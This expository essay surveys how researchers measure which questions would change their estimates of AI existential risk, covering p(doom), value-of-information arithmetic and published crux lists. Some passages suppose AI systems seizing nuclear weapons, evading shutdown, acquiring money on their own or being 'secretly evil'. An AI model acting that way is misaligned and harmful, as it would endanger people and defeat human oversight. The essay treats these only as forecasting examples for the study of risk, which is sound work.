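# Asking researchers which questions would change their minds about existential risk from AI

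## What it means for a question to change someone's mind about AI risk

Some people who study artificial intelligence (AI) think it could cause an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Others who know the technology just as well consider the chance tiny. Many people on both sides give their own probability of such a catastrophe, informally called p(doom). This number is a degree of belief, because there are no past cases from which to calculate it.

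In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, two groups still disagreed widely after eight weeks of reading and arguing about the subject. Experts who worried about AI gave a median chance of 20% that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The other group, mostly superforecasters (generalist forecasters with unusually accurate records on short-term questions), gave a median of 0.12%. The first median was about 170 times the second, although both groups used the same written definition of existential catastrophe, which covered extinction and any collapse that leaves the world with less than $1 trillion of yearly output, or fewer than a million people, for at least a million years.

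### What an estimate leaves out

Outside such studies, people rarely agree on a definition first. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists four things a speaker may have in mind: the chance that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, the chance that everyone dies shortly after somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as a person across most mental work), and the chance that everyone dies shortly after somebody builds superintelligence, which would far exceed any person. Different doubts are relevant to each. For example, someone who thinks today's language models will never lead to AGI has a good reason to put the ten-year risk low, but that reason doesn't apply once the question assumes AGI has been built. The answer then depends on whether AGI would quickly become superintelligence and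 on how hard it would be to align a superintelligence, that is, to make it pursue what people intend.

People also differ over what counts as doom. A commenter under King's essay imagined Alice and Bob, who both expect AI to take control away from humanity and both doubt that it will kill everyone. Alice puts the chance of doom at 90% because she counts the loss of control, while Bob says 5% because he counts only everyone being killed. They agree about what will happen, but Bob thinks losing control is an acceptable trade-off, and this disagreement can't be inferred from their figures. Another commenter quoted the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which favours Alice's usage. A third thought the term was so confusing in public debate that people should talk directly about extinction or an AI takeover instead.

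The opposite mistake is to assume that people who give the same probability hold the same view. *Taboo P(doom)* describes two people with the same estimate, one of whom fears that AI will kill humans for their atoms, while the other fears a gradual loss of power in which nobody dies and most people live well. Preventing these two outcomes may take quite different work.

The time window and the outcome can account for much of a disagreement. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its two groups about the next thousand years, and about a wider set of harms that included a halving of the population and very low human well-being, the median was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the skeptics spread it over the whole millennium. The conditions in a question also affect the answer. Kestin and Soares (2026),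 in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked an audience at Harvard for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment resulting from "unimpeded AI development". Someone who expects governments to step in could consistently give a high figure for that question and a low p(doom).

Even with the wording fixed, an estimate doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, divides a person's view into three weights that add up to one: certainty that catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). The probability is then C / (C + N), which leaves out ignorance. A person with weights of 0.25, 0.75 and 0 and a person with almost no knowledge, whose weights are 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, therefore both arrive at 25%.

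The difference matters a lot to anyone hoping to change their minds. Suppose both people find evidence against catastrophe worth one hundredth of the total weight. The well-informed person moves a hundredth from C to N and ends at a 24% chance of catastrophe. The ignorant person moves it from I to N and drops to about 7%. Lohn's weights are illustrations, and he knew of nobody who had yet applied the method to AI risk. He also grants that people may be worse at judging such weights than at judging probabilities, since analysts have had more practice with probabilities.

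Vague words are hardly better than vague numbers, though. In *Double Crux*, a chapter of a Center for Applied Rationality handbook, Sabien retells a story about Sherman Kent, who worked at the CIA in the 1950s. Kent's analysts had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report, but he found that they meant chances anywhere from 20% to 80%. A figure at least removes that ambiguity. *In partial defence of p(doom)* makes a related case for asking people at AI companies for their number first. It argues that an answer below 1% suggests the person probably hasn't encountered the arguments, though a skeptic would dispute this. If the answer is 80%, the conversation can go straight to what the person ought to be doing. On this view, p(doom) is a quick way to notice a disagreement before looking for its source.

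### Cruxes

People who write about AI risk call the source of such a disagreement a crux. In April 2024 Aryeh Englander asked readers of the online forum LessWrong to list theirs, and he gave a test for what to include. A proposition is a crux for a person if

1. she thinks there is at least a 5% chance that it is true,
2. she thinks there is at least a 5% chance that it is false, and
3. her estimate of the risk would shift by at least 5% depending on which it is.

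Englander's own wording was "non-trivial", and he offered the 5% only to make that concrete. He added that a crux can be a variable, such as the year in which AGI arrives, with "later than some year" and "earlier than some year" replacing true and false. He also noted that propositions that would have little effect individually can be cruxes in combination. Two of his examples are that AI systems could defeat humanity if they wanted to, and that seeking power is "instrumentally convergent", meaning that systems with very different aims would all find power useful for reaching them. Someone who doubts both may barely change their view on learning that one is true, but change it a lot on learning that both are.

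Figures from the Forecasting Research Institute illustrate the test. A person who puts the risk at 25% considers a proposition 20% likely. If it proves true, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if false, it will rise to 29.7%. These outcomes are 23.5 points apart, so the proposition is a crux by a wide margin. Her two possible estimates, weighted by how likely each answer is, must average to her present one (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25). Otherwise she would expect her estimate to move in a particular direction, and she should have changed it already.

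This constraint is awkward to apply to skeptics. For someone at 0.12%, the skeptical group's median, the largest possible shift comes from a proposition she thinks is only 5% likely and without which she sees no risk. If it proves true, her estimate rises to 0.12 / 0.05, or 2.4%. That shift is less than five points, so if Englander's third condition means percentage points, she has no cruxes, and neither does anyone whose estimate is below 0.25%. If the condition means 5% of her estimate, a shift of 0.006 points is enough and almost any proposition qualifies. A fair comparison between a worried person's cruxes and a skeptic's therefore needs a measure that suits both. The institute made one by comparing how informative a question is with how informative it would be to know whether the catastrophe happens.

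The first two conditions also exclude events that a person thinks very unlikely but that would greatly change her view if they happened. Excluding them is reasonable for a list of open questions, and the institute has proposed looking for them separately, as "red and green flags".

### Double crux

The word "crux" comes from "double crux", a discussion technique that the Center for Applied Rationality taught in its workshops and that *Double crux* (Sabien, 2017) explained to a wider public. Two people who disagree about a statement A look for a second statement B that they also disagree about and that could change either person's mind about A. They first pin down the disagreement, preferably with a specific case. Each then lists the beliefs that support their own position, and they compare lists for an overlap. When they find one, they phrase it as an if-then statement and check whether either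 has unspoken doubts about it. Often they have to repeat the process with B, then C or D, until they reach something they can look up or test.

Sabien uses school uniforms as an example. Two people have succeeded once both accept that schools should have uniforms if and only if uniforms prevent bullying. They may still disagree about whether they do, but somebody can study that.

A crux for one person often doesn't work as a double crux. The Forecasting Research Institute's two groups gave almost the same median chance, 88% among the concerned and 90% among the skeptics, that AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. Suppose a concerned participant shares her group's median, puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and thinks catastrophe impossible without such AI. Her estimate would fall to zero if such AI never arrived and rise to about 23% if it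 did, so its arrival is a crux for her. But raising it with a skeptic who thinks it about as likely as she does would not help resolve their disagreement. In general, the questions that mattered most to one group were not the ones that mattered most to the other.

Sabien reports some early success with double crux but says that nobody has formally studied it. A reader of the handbook chapter raised a more basic worry after watching people practise the technique on a dispute much like judging a surgeon's work when neither party knows any medicine. They searched their own minds for a testable belief when they needed a textbook. The objection applies to any exercise that consists of asking people what would change their minds, since they can only name considerations that have already occurred to them.

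It is not always clear whether a mind has changed. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, scholars who had done joint research with an opponent in a dispute reported whether it had shifted anyone's beliefs. About 34% said it had, 24% said it had not, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated". Several in the last group had kept their theory but learned where it stops applying. Sabien would call that progress, but it may not change the probability a person gives.

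### Changing a belief and changing a decision

A question can pass Englander's test and still make no practical difference. One of the institute's skeptics wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy, because both are "too damn high". Evidence that moved this person's estimate between those figures would change their belief a great deal but not their policy advice. Evidence changes a decision only if it moves a person's estimate past the point where they would act differently, and that point varies with what people value and what they can do.

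An answer can also change what someone does without changing their overall estimate of the risk. Suppose a funder thinks extinction and a slow loss of human control are equally likely, then learns that nearly all the danger lies in the slow loss of control. Her total p(doom) may not move, but she now has reason to pay for different work. Sabien advises people in a double crux to talk about actions wherever they can, because "we should do X before Y" is easier to argue about than "X is better than Y". Most attempts to collect cruxes about AI have focused on beliefs instead, so a long list of cruxes is a much better guide to what people would find persuasive than to which research would change their plans.

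Many questions about AI are interesting without being cruxes for existential risk. The institute's participants found that the near-term economic effects of AI, which people discuss constantly, would barely change their estimates of the risk. A finance minister may still badly need to know those effects for other reasons.

Researchers and forum writers have looked for the questions that matter in several ways. Some have published their own lists, offered prizes, or issued open calls like Englander's, which drew a handful of replies. Survey teams and interviewers have questioned AI researchers directly, and recorded debates let a listener look for where two speakers begin to disagree. Forecasting researchers also interview experts to find nearer events, called indicators, whose occurrence would raise or lower the risk. Adversarial collaborations such as the institute's bring concerned and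 skeptical people together to search for these questions. Other efforts break a broad question into narrower claims that evidence can support or undermine. To compare the resulting questions, forecasters calculate each one's value of information, roughly how much a person should expect the answer to change her view.

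## How the value of a question is measured

Two reports from the Forecasting Research Institute apply this kind of calculation to AI risk. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, scored questions drawn from interviews with experts. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, scored the questions that came up in the adversarial collaboration between the concerned and skeptical groups. Their ultimate questions, written U, differ slightly. In *Conditional Trees* U is human extinction caused by AI by 2100, with extinction meaning a world population below 5,000, while in the other report U is an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The arithmetic is the same, and it needs three numbers from each person:

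- P(U), her present probability of the catastrophe
- P(c), her probability that a nearer event c, the possible crux, will happen
- P(U | c), the probability she would give to the catastrophe if she learned that c had happened

The researchers calculated a fourth number, P(U | not c), from the other three. It is the probability she would assign to U if she learned that c had not happened.

P(U | c) describes what she would believe about U if she learned c, which may differ from what c would cause. For example, superforecasters thought extinction slightly less likely if nobody had built an aligned AGI by 2070. McCaslin and colleagues suspect the superforecasters were imagining a world with no AGI at all.

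### The averaging rule

If the catastrophe happens, it happens either along with c or without it. Adding the two possibilities gives

P(U) = P(c) × P(U | c) + P(not c) × P(U | not c)

The earlier example of a person at 25% relies on this constraint. Someone who says that an event would alarm her must also be at least slightly reassured if it doesn't happen.

An imaginary person, Mara, puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and considers two invented questions. The grid question is whether an AI system will shut down a national power grid by 2035 without any person intending it. Mara thinks this is 20% likely, and a yes would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 30%. The weapons question is whether an AI system will seize a country's nuclear weapons by 2035. She thinks this is 1% likely, and a yes would raise her estimate to 90%.

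The rule also determines her probability of U if these events don't happen. For the grid question, P(U | not c) is (0.10 − 0.2 × 0.3) / 0.8, or 5%, so a 20% chance that her probability rises 20 points balances an 80% chance that it falls five. For the weapons question, P(U | not c) is (0.10 − 0.01 × 0.9) / 0.99, or about 9.2%, so a 1% chance of an 80-point rise balances a 99% chance of a fall of about 0.8 points.

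The rule also limits P(U | c) to at most P(U) / P(c), because P(U | not c) can't be negative. For the grid question, that limit is 50%. For a skeptic who puts P(U) at 0.1% and P(c) at 20%, it is 0.5%. If he answers 1%, he is treating the catastrophe and c together as more likely than the catastrophe alone, which is known as the conjunction fallacy. McCaslin and colleagues found that forecasters often made this mistake at first, so their survey checked each answer and asked for a revision when the numbers were inconsistent.

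That check catches impossible answers but can miss careless ones. Suppose Mara says 45% for the grid question when her real view is nearer 30%. Her answer is under the ceiling, but it implies that her estimate would drop to 1.25% if no such blackout occurred, which she has never said and might well deny. Asking for all four numbers would reveal the mismatch, but it would also mean more work for people who already find conditional forecasts hard.

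### Value of information

To score a question, the institute measures how far each possible answer would move a person and averages the two distances, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in statistics of how different one probability distribution is from another. For a yes-or-no outcome, the divergence of a new probability q from an old one p is

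D(q, p) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

and the value of information (VOI) of a question is

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

Rosenberg and colleagues explain VOI through the log score, which grades forecasts by the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. VOI is the improvement a forecaster should expect in her log score on the ultimate question from learning the answer to c. With logarithms to base 2, VOI is measured in bits, where one bit is what a person learns from the toss of a fair coin.

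A change of one percentage point means much more near zero than in the middle of the scale. By the divergence, a move from 0.1% to 1.1% is about 80 times as large as a move from 50% to 51%. Averaging the movement in percentage points would be simpler, but it would count the two moves equally. The difference matters here because many people's estimates of existential risk from AI are a fraction of a percent.

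| | Grid question | Weapons question |
|---|---|---|
| P(c) | 20% | 1% |
| P(U \| c) | 30% | 90% |
| P(U \| not c) | 5% | 9.2% |
| Divergence if c happens | 0.222 bits | 2.536 bits |
| Divergence if c does not happen | 0.024 bits | 0.0005 bits |
| VOI | 0.064 bits | 0.026 bits |
| Share of the maximum | 13.6% | 5.5% |

Mara would learn about eleven times as much from the seizure of nuclear weapons as from the blackout, but she thinks the seizure is twenty times less likely. She would also learn almost nothing if it didn't happen, because she already expects that. About 30% of the grid question's value comes from the possibility that no such blackout happens by 2035, which would give her a real reason to worry less.

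The grid question easily passes Englander's test, since each answer has at least a 5% chance and the two possible estimates are 25 points apart. The weapons question fails because Mara gives the event less than a 5% chance, even though the answers would leave her about 81 points apart. A question she considers a coin toss, where one answer would put her at 12.5% and the other at 7.5%, would just pass, yet its VOI is only about 0.005 bits, a fifth of the weapons question's. Englander's cut-offs are handy for compiling a list of questions in conversation, but VOI is better for ranking them because a large update can make up for a low probability.

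VOI is also a quantity that information theorists call mutual information. Replacing P(U | c) with P(U and c) / P(c) turns the ratio inside the logarithm into

P(U and c) / (P(U) × P(c))

which compares how often the two events occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated. If c has no bearing on U, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is zero and the question is worth nothing.

### The share of the maximum

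The most informative question anybody could ask is the ultimate question itself. Its value to a person is the entropy of U, a measure of how uncertain she is:

H(U) = −P(U) × log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × log(1 − P(U))

At a probability of 10%, the maximum value of information (VOI) is 0.469 bits. Dividing a question's VOI by this maximum gives its percentage of maximum VOI (POM VOI). For the grid question, that is 0.064 / 0.469, or 13.6%.

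Without this step, skeptics' questions would look trivial. The entropy is 0.72 bits at 20%, the concerned group's median, and about 0.013 bits at the skeptics' 0.12%, less than a fiftieth as much. McCaslin and colleagues describe a man who puts the risk at one in a million. He can believe there is at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that he will ever learn something that raises his estimate to 0.1%, so no question he could ask would have a high VOI.

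Rosenberg and colleagues give two examples to show how informative their better questions were. The worried person described earlier starts at 25% and would move to 6.2% or 29.7%. A skeptic starts at 1% and would move to 3.37% if an event he thinks 20% likely happens, or to 0.41% if it doesn't. The formulas above give 0.042 bits for the worried person's question and only 0.0077 for the skeptic's. These are about 5% and 9% of their respective maximums, so the skeptic's question would resolve a larger share of his uncertainty.

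McCaslin and colleagues read POM VOI as the fraction of a person's uncertainty that the answer removes "in expectation". In their technical note, they also equate the divergence for a single answer with the drop in entropy that follows it, but the two are equal only after averaging over both answers. If the blackout happens, Mara learns something, yet her entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.88 bits because 30% is a less certain position than 10%.

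Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, describes work with Rajashree Agrawal in which a forecaster gives all four numbers and the formula doesn't require them to agree. In her example, someone starts at 10%, thinks through a related event, and then gives conditional estimates that imply 13% under the averaging rule. Molly treats the mismatch as a sign that the question was informative.

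If an expert revises her initial forecast while considering a question, the score mixes the effect of reconsidering with the value of the answer. Suppose Mara first says 10%, then says 13% both for the case where c happens and for the case where it doesn't. Whether c happens makes no difference to her forecast, yet the formula gives about 0.007 bits, or 1.4% of the maximum, because she changed her forecast when she thought again. A fairer score would start from the revised 13%. Still, the prompt to reconsider may be the most useful part of the exercise for drawing out what an expert believes.

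Raw scores also depend on the base of the logarithm. Molly's published code, which she describes as following the institute's, has a label saying "bits" but takes logarithms to base 10, so its results must be multiplied by 3.32 to convert them to bits. The institute's worked figures for disagreement also fit base 10. Percentages of the maximum are the same in any base.

### The value of discrimination

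While VOI concerns one person, the value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much an answer should change the disagreement between two. The institute calculates their present disagreement by adding the divergence of the first person's P(U) from the second's to the divergence of the second's from the first's. It does the same for the estimates they would hold if c happened and for those they would hold if it didn't, then averages the two results. VOD is the present disagreement minus that average. It is positive if the two should end up closer together and negative if they should end up further apart. Dividing it by the present disagreement gives a percentage of the maximum.

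The average needs a probability for c, and the two people may have very different ones. The institute takes the geometric mean of their odds. If one says 99% and the other 1%, their odds are 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, so the geometric mean is even odds, or 50%.

Rosenberg and colleagues use those figures in an example about AGI. Alice thinks AGI is 99% likely to arrive, and Bob thinks it is 1% likely. Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 60% with or without AGI. Bob puts it at 60% with AGI and 0.4% without, so his overall estimate is about 1%. Using base-10 logarithms, their disagreement is about 1.28. It falls to zero if AGI arrives and rises to about 1.5 if it doesn't. Weighting the two outcomes equally gives a VOD of about 0.52, or 40% of their initial disagreement.

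The question looks excellent for the pair at a 50% probability of c, but neither Alice nor Bob accepts that probability. Alice's probability implies that their disagreement will almost certainly vanish, while Bob's 1% implies that it will almost certainly grow and gives a VOD of about −0.24. Both would agree to wait for the answer, each expecting it to support their own view. The VOD calculated at 50% is best understood as an outsider's estimate that doesn't take sides on c.

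The example also shows that two people can disagree about a question that is a crux for only one of them. The question's VOI for Alice is zero because her estimate is 60% either way. For Bob it is over 40% of the maximum, and almost all of that comes from an event he considers very unlikely. A good argument about whether AGI will arrive could therefore change Bob's estimate a lot but would not change Alice's.

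### Very small probabilities

Rare events have a large effect on these scores, and people have little practice at estimating them. One superforecaster in the *Conditional Trees* survey put the risk of extinction at 0.1%, gave one warning event a 0.5% chance, and would have raised the extinction estimate to 10% if that event happened. These answers are coherent, and the question scored 25% of the maximum. The average score across all eight respondents was 3.55%, so the other seven averaged about half a percent.

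Small changes to such answers can change the score greatly. If the respondent had answered 1% instead of 10%, the score would have dropped from 25% to 0.9%. If the respondent had started from an overall risk of 0.4% and kept the other answers the same, the score would have been 4.5%. That difference in overall risk is realistic, because one of the superforecasters moved from 0.1% to 0.4% between two of the institute's surveys, months apart. Few people could confidently say which of those two risk estimates was their real view.

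Rosenberg and colleagues reported the median participant's VOI, which limits the influence of any single answer. McCaslin and colleagues preferred the mean because, they argued, an outlier in a group of eight may represent a faction in the wider population. A single respondent can't show whether that faction exists, however. McCaslin and colleagues also reported a version of VOI adjusted for each person's tendency to give high or low scores, and they resampled the answers to see which rankings were stable. No difference between questions within a group was statistically significant.

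More fundamentally, there is little experimental evidence on whether people's conditional forecasts are accurate, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge. Most research on forecasting accuracy covers forecasts of two years or less, while the study's questions ran from 2030 to 2070. VOI measures how much a person expects to learn, based on her current forecasts. She may react quite differently when the event happens. The institute proposes to check this by surveying participants again once the 2030 questions have answers.

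### Overlapping questions

The VOI of several questions together isn't necessarily the sum of their individual VOIs. If two questions like the grid question would always get the same answer, they are worth 0.064 bits together, the same as either one alone. Two questions can also be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Suppose Mara thinks a catastrophe will occur if and only if two independent propositions are both true, and gives each about a 32% chance. Learning whether one of them is true removes 39% of her uncertainty on average, but learning about both removes all of it.

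How much two questions overlap depends on the person. Molly imagines Arjun, who thinks about the world in terms of "institutional competence", so two questions about how governments handle different crises are nearly the same question to him. Bernice thinks of the crises separately and wants both answers, so a single ranking for everyone would mislead one of them.

The thorough solution is to ask for a probability for every combination of answers. McCaslin and colleagues did this for four questions, which gave sixteen scenarios. The number of scenarios doubles with each added question, so all thirteen of their questions would have needed 8,192. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about each crux separately and say they therefore don't know how the cruxes would interact.

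A question can also overlap with the catastrophe itself. "Will AI have killed most of humanity by 2099?" would score close to the maximum but be useless as a warning. Molly bans any question whose criteria overlap with those of the ultimate question. The institute mostly avoided the problem by asking about events decades before 2100, but the formula gives no extra credit for an answer due in 2030 over one due in 2070.

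### Being wrong about the crux

VOI also depends on the person's own P(c). Suppose Theo agrees with Mara that the chance of catastrophe is 30% if AI causes a blackout and 5% if it doesn't, but unlike her, he thinks the blackout is only 1% likely. His overall estimate is then 5.25%, and the grid question is worth under 0.005 bits to him, or 1.5% of the maximum, so he would reasonably ignore it. But if Mara's estimate of the blackout's probability is right, he is ignoring one of the things most likely to change his mind.

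Rosenberg and colleagues address this by keeping Theo's own reactions to each answer but weighting them by the other side's probability for c. With Mara's 20%, the grid question is worth about 0.09 bits to Theo, some twenty times its value under his own probability. The larger value is how much Mara expects Theo to learn. Applying the concerned group's probabilities to the skeptics moved a question about tests for dangerous AI capabilities from eighth place to second. The researchers suggest that there is an opportunity for a bet where the two rankings differ widely.

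The averaging rule no longer holds in this version. Going by her own probabilities, Mara can coherently expect Theo to move from 5.25% to 10% on average, even though he can't. For the same reason, his entropy no longer caps the score, so expressing the score as a percentage of the maximum would mean little. Using Mara's probability for a blackout also corrects only for Theo's error about how likely one is, and won't reveal whether he is wrong about what it would imply.

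Rosenberg and colleagues leave out P(c) when they search for red and green flags. The seizure of nuclear weapons would be a red flag for Mara because it would multiply her estimate by nine. Such a list can help a government decide in advance what should trigger an emergency response, but it is a poor guide to what researchers should study this year, because most of the events on it will probably never happen.

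### Information that changes a decision

Decision theorists have long used "value of information" in a stricter sense. They define it as the difference between the result a person can expect if she waits for the answer before choosing and the result she can expect if she chooses the best act now. An answer that wouldn't change her choice has no value, however much it changes her beliefs.

Suppose Mara advises a government that could buy a safeguard certain to prevent a catastrophe costing 100 units. At a 10% probability of catastrophe, the expected loss is 10 units, so the government should buy the safeguard if it costs less than that.

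| Cost of the safeguard | Best choice now | Value of the grid answer | Value of the weapons answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units | Buy | 0 | 0 |
| 7 units | Buy | 1.6 | 0 |
| 15 units | Don't buy | 3 | 0.75 |
| 40 units | Don't buy | 0 | 0.5 |

If the safeguard costs 15 units, the government would buy it only after a blackout, when the expected loss is 30. Buying it then would save 15 units, and a blackout has a 20% chance, so the answer is worth 3 units. If the safeguard costs 4 units, the government should buy it whatever it learns, so neither answer has any value. At 40 units, a seizure of nuclear weapons would justify the cost but a blackout wouldn't, so the question about the seizure is worth more despite its lower VOI. This assumes that the safeguard would still work after the seizure, which is doubtful.

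R Observatory's *Expected Value of Information* describes a software package that calculates such quantities from a model of a decision. The package can calculate the value of perfect information, which would be 8.5 units for the 15-unit safeguard, and the value of learning just one uncertain part of the model. It can also estimate the value of a study that would give only partial evidence, and the study's net benefit after subtracting its cost.

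Mara's table shows that a question with a high VOI can be worth nothing to a government whose choice is already clear. This is a counterexample to McCaslin and colleagues' argument that if the ultimate question matters for policy, nearer events matter in proportion to their likelihood and their connection to it. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making* identifies cost and relevance as two obstacles to the use of forecasting methods. Rigorous forecasting questions don't always bear on the decision at hand, and decision-makers can't always tell when they do.

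The stricter measure is harder to use in this field, though, because it requires estimates of how bad the catastrophe would be and how well the safeguard would work. Concerned and skeptical people may disagree about those as much as about the risk. The institute's version needs only three probabilities, so two people can use it to compare questions before they agree on what anyone should do.

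## Open calls, published lists and prizes

Somebody has to think of a question before its value of information can be calculated. The simplest way to find questions is to write down one's own or ask other people for theirs. Forum writers have done both since at least 2012, and two charitable funders have offered money for answers that would change their minds. Almost anyone could take part in these exercises, and few respondents attached numbers to what they wrote.

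### Lists about what to do

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), an early list on LessWrong, contained 25 questions about strategy. The author invited readers to suggest more, anonymously if they liked, and asked which three to five looked easiest to make progress on.

Only about eight of the 25 questions are factual, such as how hard it would be to create "Friendly AI" (an advanced AI that reliably benefits people) and how abrupt a "takeoff" (the rise from roughly human abilities to far greater ones) would be. Most of the others are about what readers should do, such as how to recruit talented people, deal with governments or reduce the risk of an arms race. A few are about method. Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, asked whether there was a better way to combine several people's probability estimates, a problem the Forecasting Research Institute later ran into when it calculated the value of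 discrimination.

A question like "Which interventions should we prioritize?" bears directly on a decision, which many cruxes don't. But no single fact would answer it, so someone first has to work out which narrower questions the answer depends on.

In 2020 the research group Convergence Analysis published "Crucial questions for longtermists", a collection of questions for people who give great weight to how present actions affect the distant future. It includes questions on which longtermists disagree in ways that affect their strategy, questions whose answers some of them think would change their strategy, and questions that some seem not to have noticed. It mostly leaves out moral questions and takes longtermism for granted. AI is one of many topics, along with biotechnology, nuclear war, climate change and totalitarianism.

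Each large question breaks down into smaller ones. How much longtermists should prioritise AI depends partly on how high the existential risk from AI is, which depends partly on how hard AI safety is. Judging that difficulty involves questions about how hard solvable technical problems usually are and how much people can infer from failures so far. Another smaller question is whether society would handle the problem adequately without longtermists' help. That depends, for example, on whether companies will solve safety problems simply because safer systems are more useful, and on whether clearer evidence of danger will appear and improve their behaviour.

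Two people who disagree about priorities could follow the branches down to the point where their answers differ. The collection doesn't show how much the answer at the top depends on each question at the bottom, because the branches have no probabilities. Convergence Analysis suggested that later work could address this with a survey of experts and with formal models that readers could fill in with their own answers.

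In one reply, a reader with a background in population biology commented on the question of how small a human population could be and still have enough genetic diversity to recover from a collapse. The reader thought the question reasonable but suspected that genetics mattered less than other factors. Ranking the whole collection would take a similar expert judgement on every entry.

### Unsolved problems

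In March 2023 Jacques Thibodeau, an alignment researcher, asked his colleagues *What's in your list of unsolved problems in AI alignment?* He planned to combine their lists into an "alignment mosaic" of questions and sub-questions, to be filled in as answers appeared in papers and forum posts. The mosaic would also help researchers decide what to read.

The replies were mostly research problems. One respondent said he would answer a different question and listed open problems about how agents work, beginning with which mathematical language is right for describing modularity and boundaries. A commenter objected that this first problem was ill-posed, since several mathematical languages would work. Another respondent listed what he needed to resolve or get around to carry out his own plan for alignment.

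Quintin Pope's questions were closer to cruxes. He asked whether alignment techniques would still work after AI systems had made 20 major advances in AI research on their own, and whether ordinary training tends to make powerful models "secretly evil". He also asked whether an early powerful AI could learn enough from existing biological data to design proteins for building nanoscale factories. The answer to any of these could greatly affect the risk. Pope didn't say which answers he expected or how much they would change his mind, but Thibodeau hadn't asked for that.

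An unsolved problem is a crux only for someone who is unsure whether anyone will solve it in time and who thinks the risk depends on the solution. A researcher who is certain that the problem is easy, or that it will stay unsolved, can still list it. Thibodeau's lists are therefore better evidence of what researchers want to work on than of what would change their minds. A year later, replying to Englander's call, he still hoped to produce a first version within two or three months and to use the material in a software assistant for alignment research.

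### The Crux List

In 2023 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, published *The Crux List*, which contains hundreds of questions about catastrophe caused by losing control of AGI. He included a question if he was very uncertain about it or had seen people strongly disagree with him, provided that changing someone's mind about it could plausibly affect their estimate of the risk, which is a broad criterion. The list has sections on whether intelligence confers much power, how an uncontrolled AGI might get money, whether people could shut it down, how governments would respond to early accidents, and whether anyone can know such things at all.

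Mowshowitz called the list highly incomplete and apologised that he had lacked the time to make it either longer or shorter. He also argued that AI risk involves many disagreements that affect one another, with no compact central one, and that people come to them with different knowledge and instincts. He therefore didn't expect a list to shrink to a few decisive questions. Some sections couldn't be finished even in principle. For example, he left placeholders for an infinite number of proposals for making alignment easy, because each serious proposal would raise cruxes of its own.

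He also gave a reason to expect that many entries won't be crucial. Many ask how likely X is under condition Y, and he thought such questions often came from hopeful thinking, in which people start with a future where humanity survives and then look for a path to it. One entry, for example, is Elon Musk's suggestion that AGIs might keep humans around because they find us interesting. The answer matters to someone who is counting on that, but someone who gives it a 1% chance would hardly change her estimate on learning that it was false, so by Englander's test it isn't a crux for her. Mowshowitz thought the better question was usually "What happens?" He still found other people's hopeful scenarios useful, since some contain good ideas and others are objections that will need answers.

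The questions in the first two sections are about definitions. One is whether a permanent dictatorship, or a slow and voluntary extinction that was pleasant for everyone involved, would be a catastrophe. Another is whether people have lost control if their AGIs do exactly as instructed and the result is a disaster. Mowshowitz linked to a Twitter thread in which people disagreed strongly about most of 20 concrete scenarios. He would have preferred to ask how good or bad each future is on a numerical scale, although he admitted that this would complicate matters further.

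One reader responded with 14 more questions about interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour, and offered to survey people on them.

### Sorting the skeptics

*Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, partly inspired by Mowshowitz's list, lists positions rather than questions. It sorts reasons for not worrying about superintelligence by the step of the argument that a skeptic rejects, and includes the few opinion polls relevant to each.

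| Label | Position | Polling cited |
|---|---|---|
| Fizzlers | Superintelligence won't arrive, will take a very long time, or will come too late because civilisation ends first | 11% in a UK poll said AI will never reach human-level intelligence; 22% of 97 AI researchers said in 2022 that AGI will never happen |
| How-skeptics | It couldn't take over or destroy the world | 34% of UK respondents who put the risk below 1% |
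| Why-skeptics | It wouldn't want to | 35% of the same respondents |
| Solvabilists | People will solve the problem in time | None |
| Anthropociders | An AI takeover would be a good thing | 10% in a 2023 survey said the universe would be better without humans |

The polls fit the positions loosely. A person can think the universe would be better without humans and still not welcome an AI takeover. But one figure shows how misleading a list can be about which views are common. Among the UK respondents who put the risk below 1%, 61% explained that they expected something else to destroy civilisation first. In the taxonomy this is a sub-heading under Fizzlers, with no more prominence than the view that AI lies very far in the future. Nobody could have guessed from the headings that it was the most common of the three reasons reported for that group. (The three figures add up to 130%, so respondents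 must have been able to give more than one reason.)

The taxonomy treats each position as enough on its own to dismiss the risk, but notes that people can also combine weaker versions of several. How much one answer can teach them depends on which they do. Suppose Nadia gives a 30% chance to each of the first four positions, treats them as independent, and expects a catastrophe if all four are false. Her estimate of the risk is 0.7 to the fourth power, or 24%. Omar also says 24%, but only because he is 76% sure that superintelligence is impossible, and he expects a catastrophe if it isn't. Learning whether it is possible would remove all of Omar's uncertainty, while settling any one position would remove about 18% of Nadia's. A list of positions can't show which kind of skeptic is more common, although the taxonomy's author thought that many resemble Omar in holding a firm view on a single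 issue.

### The replies to Englander

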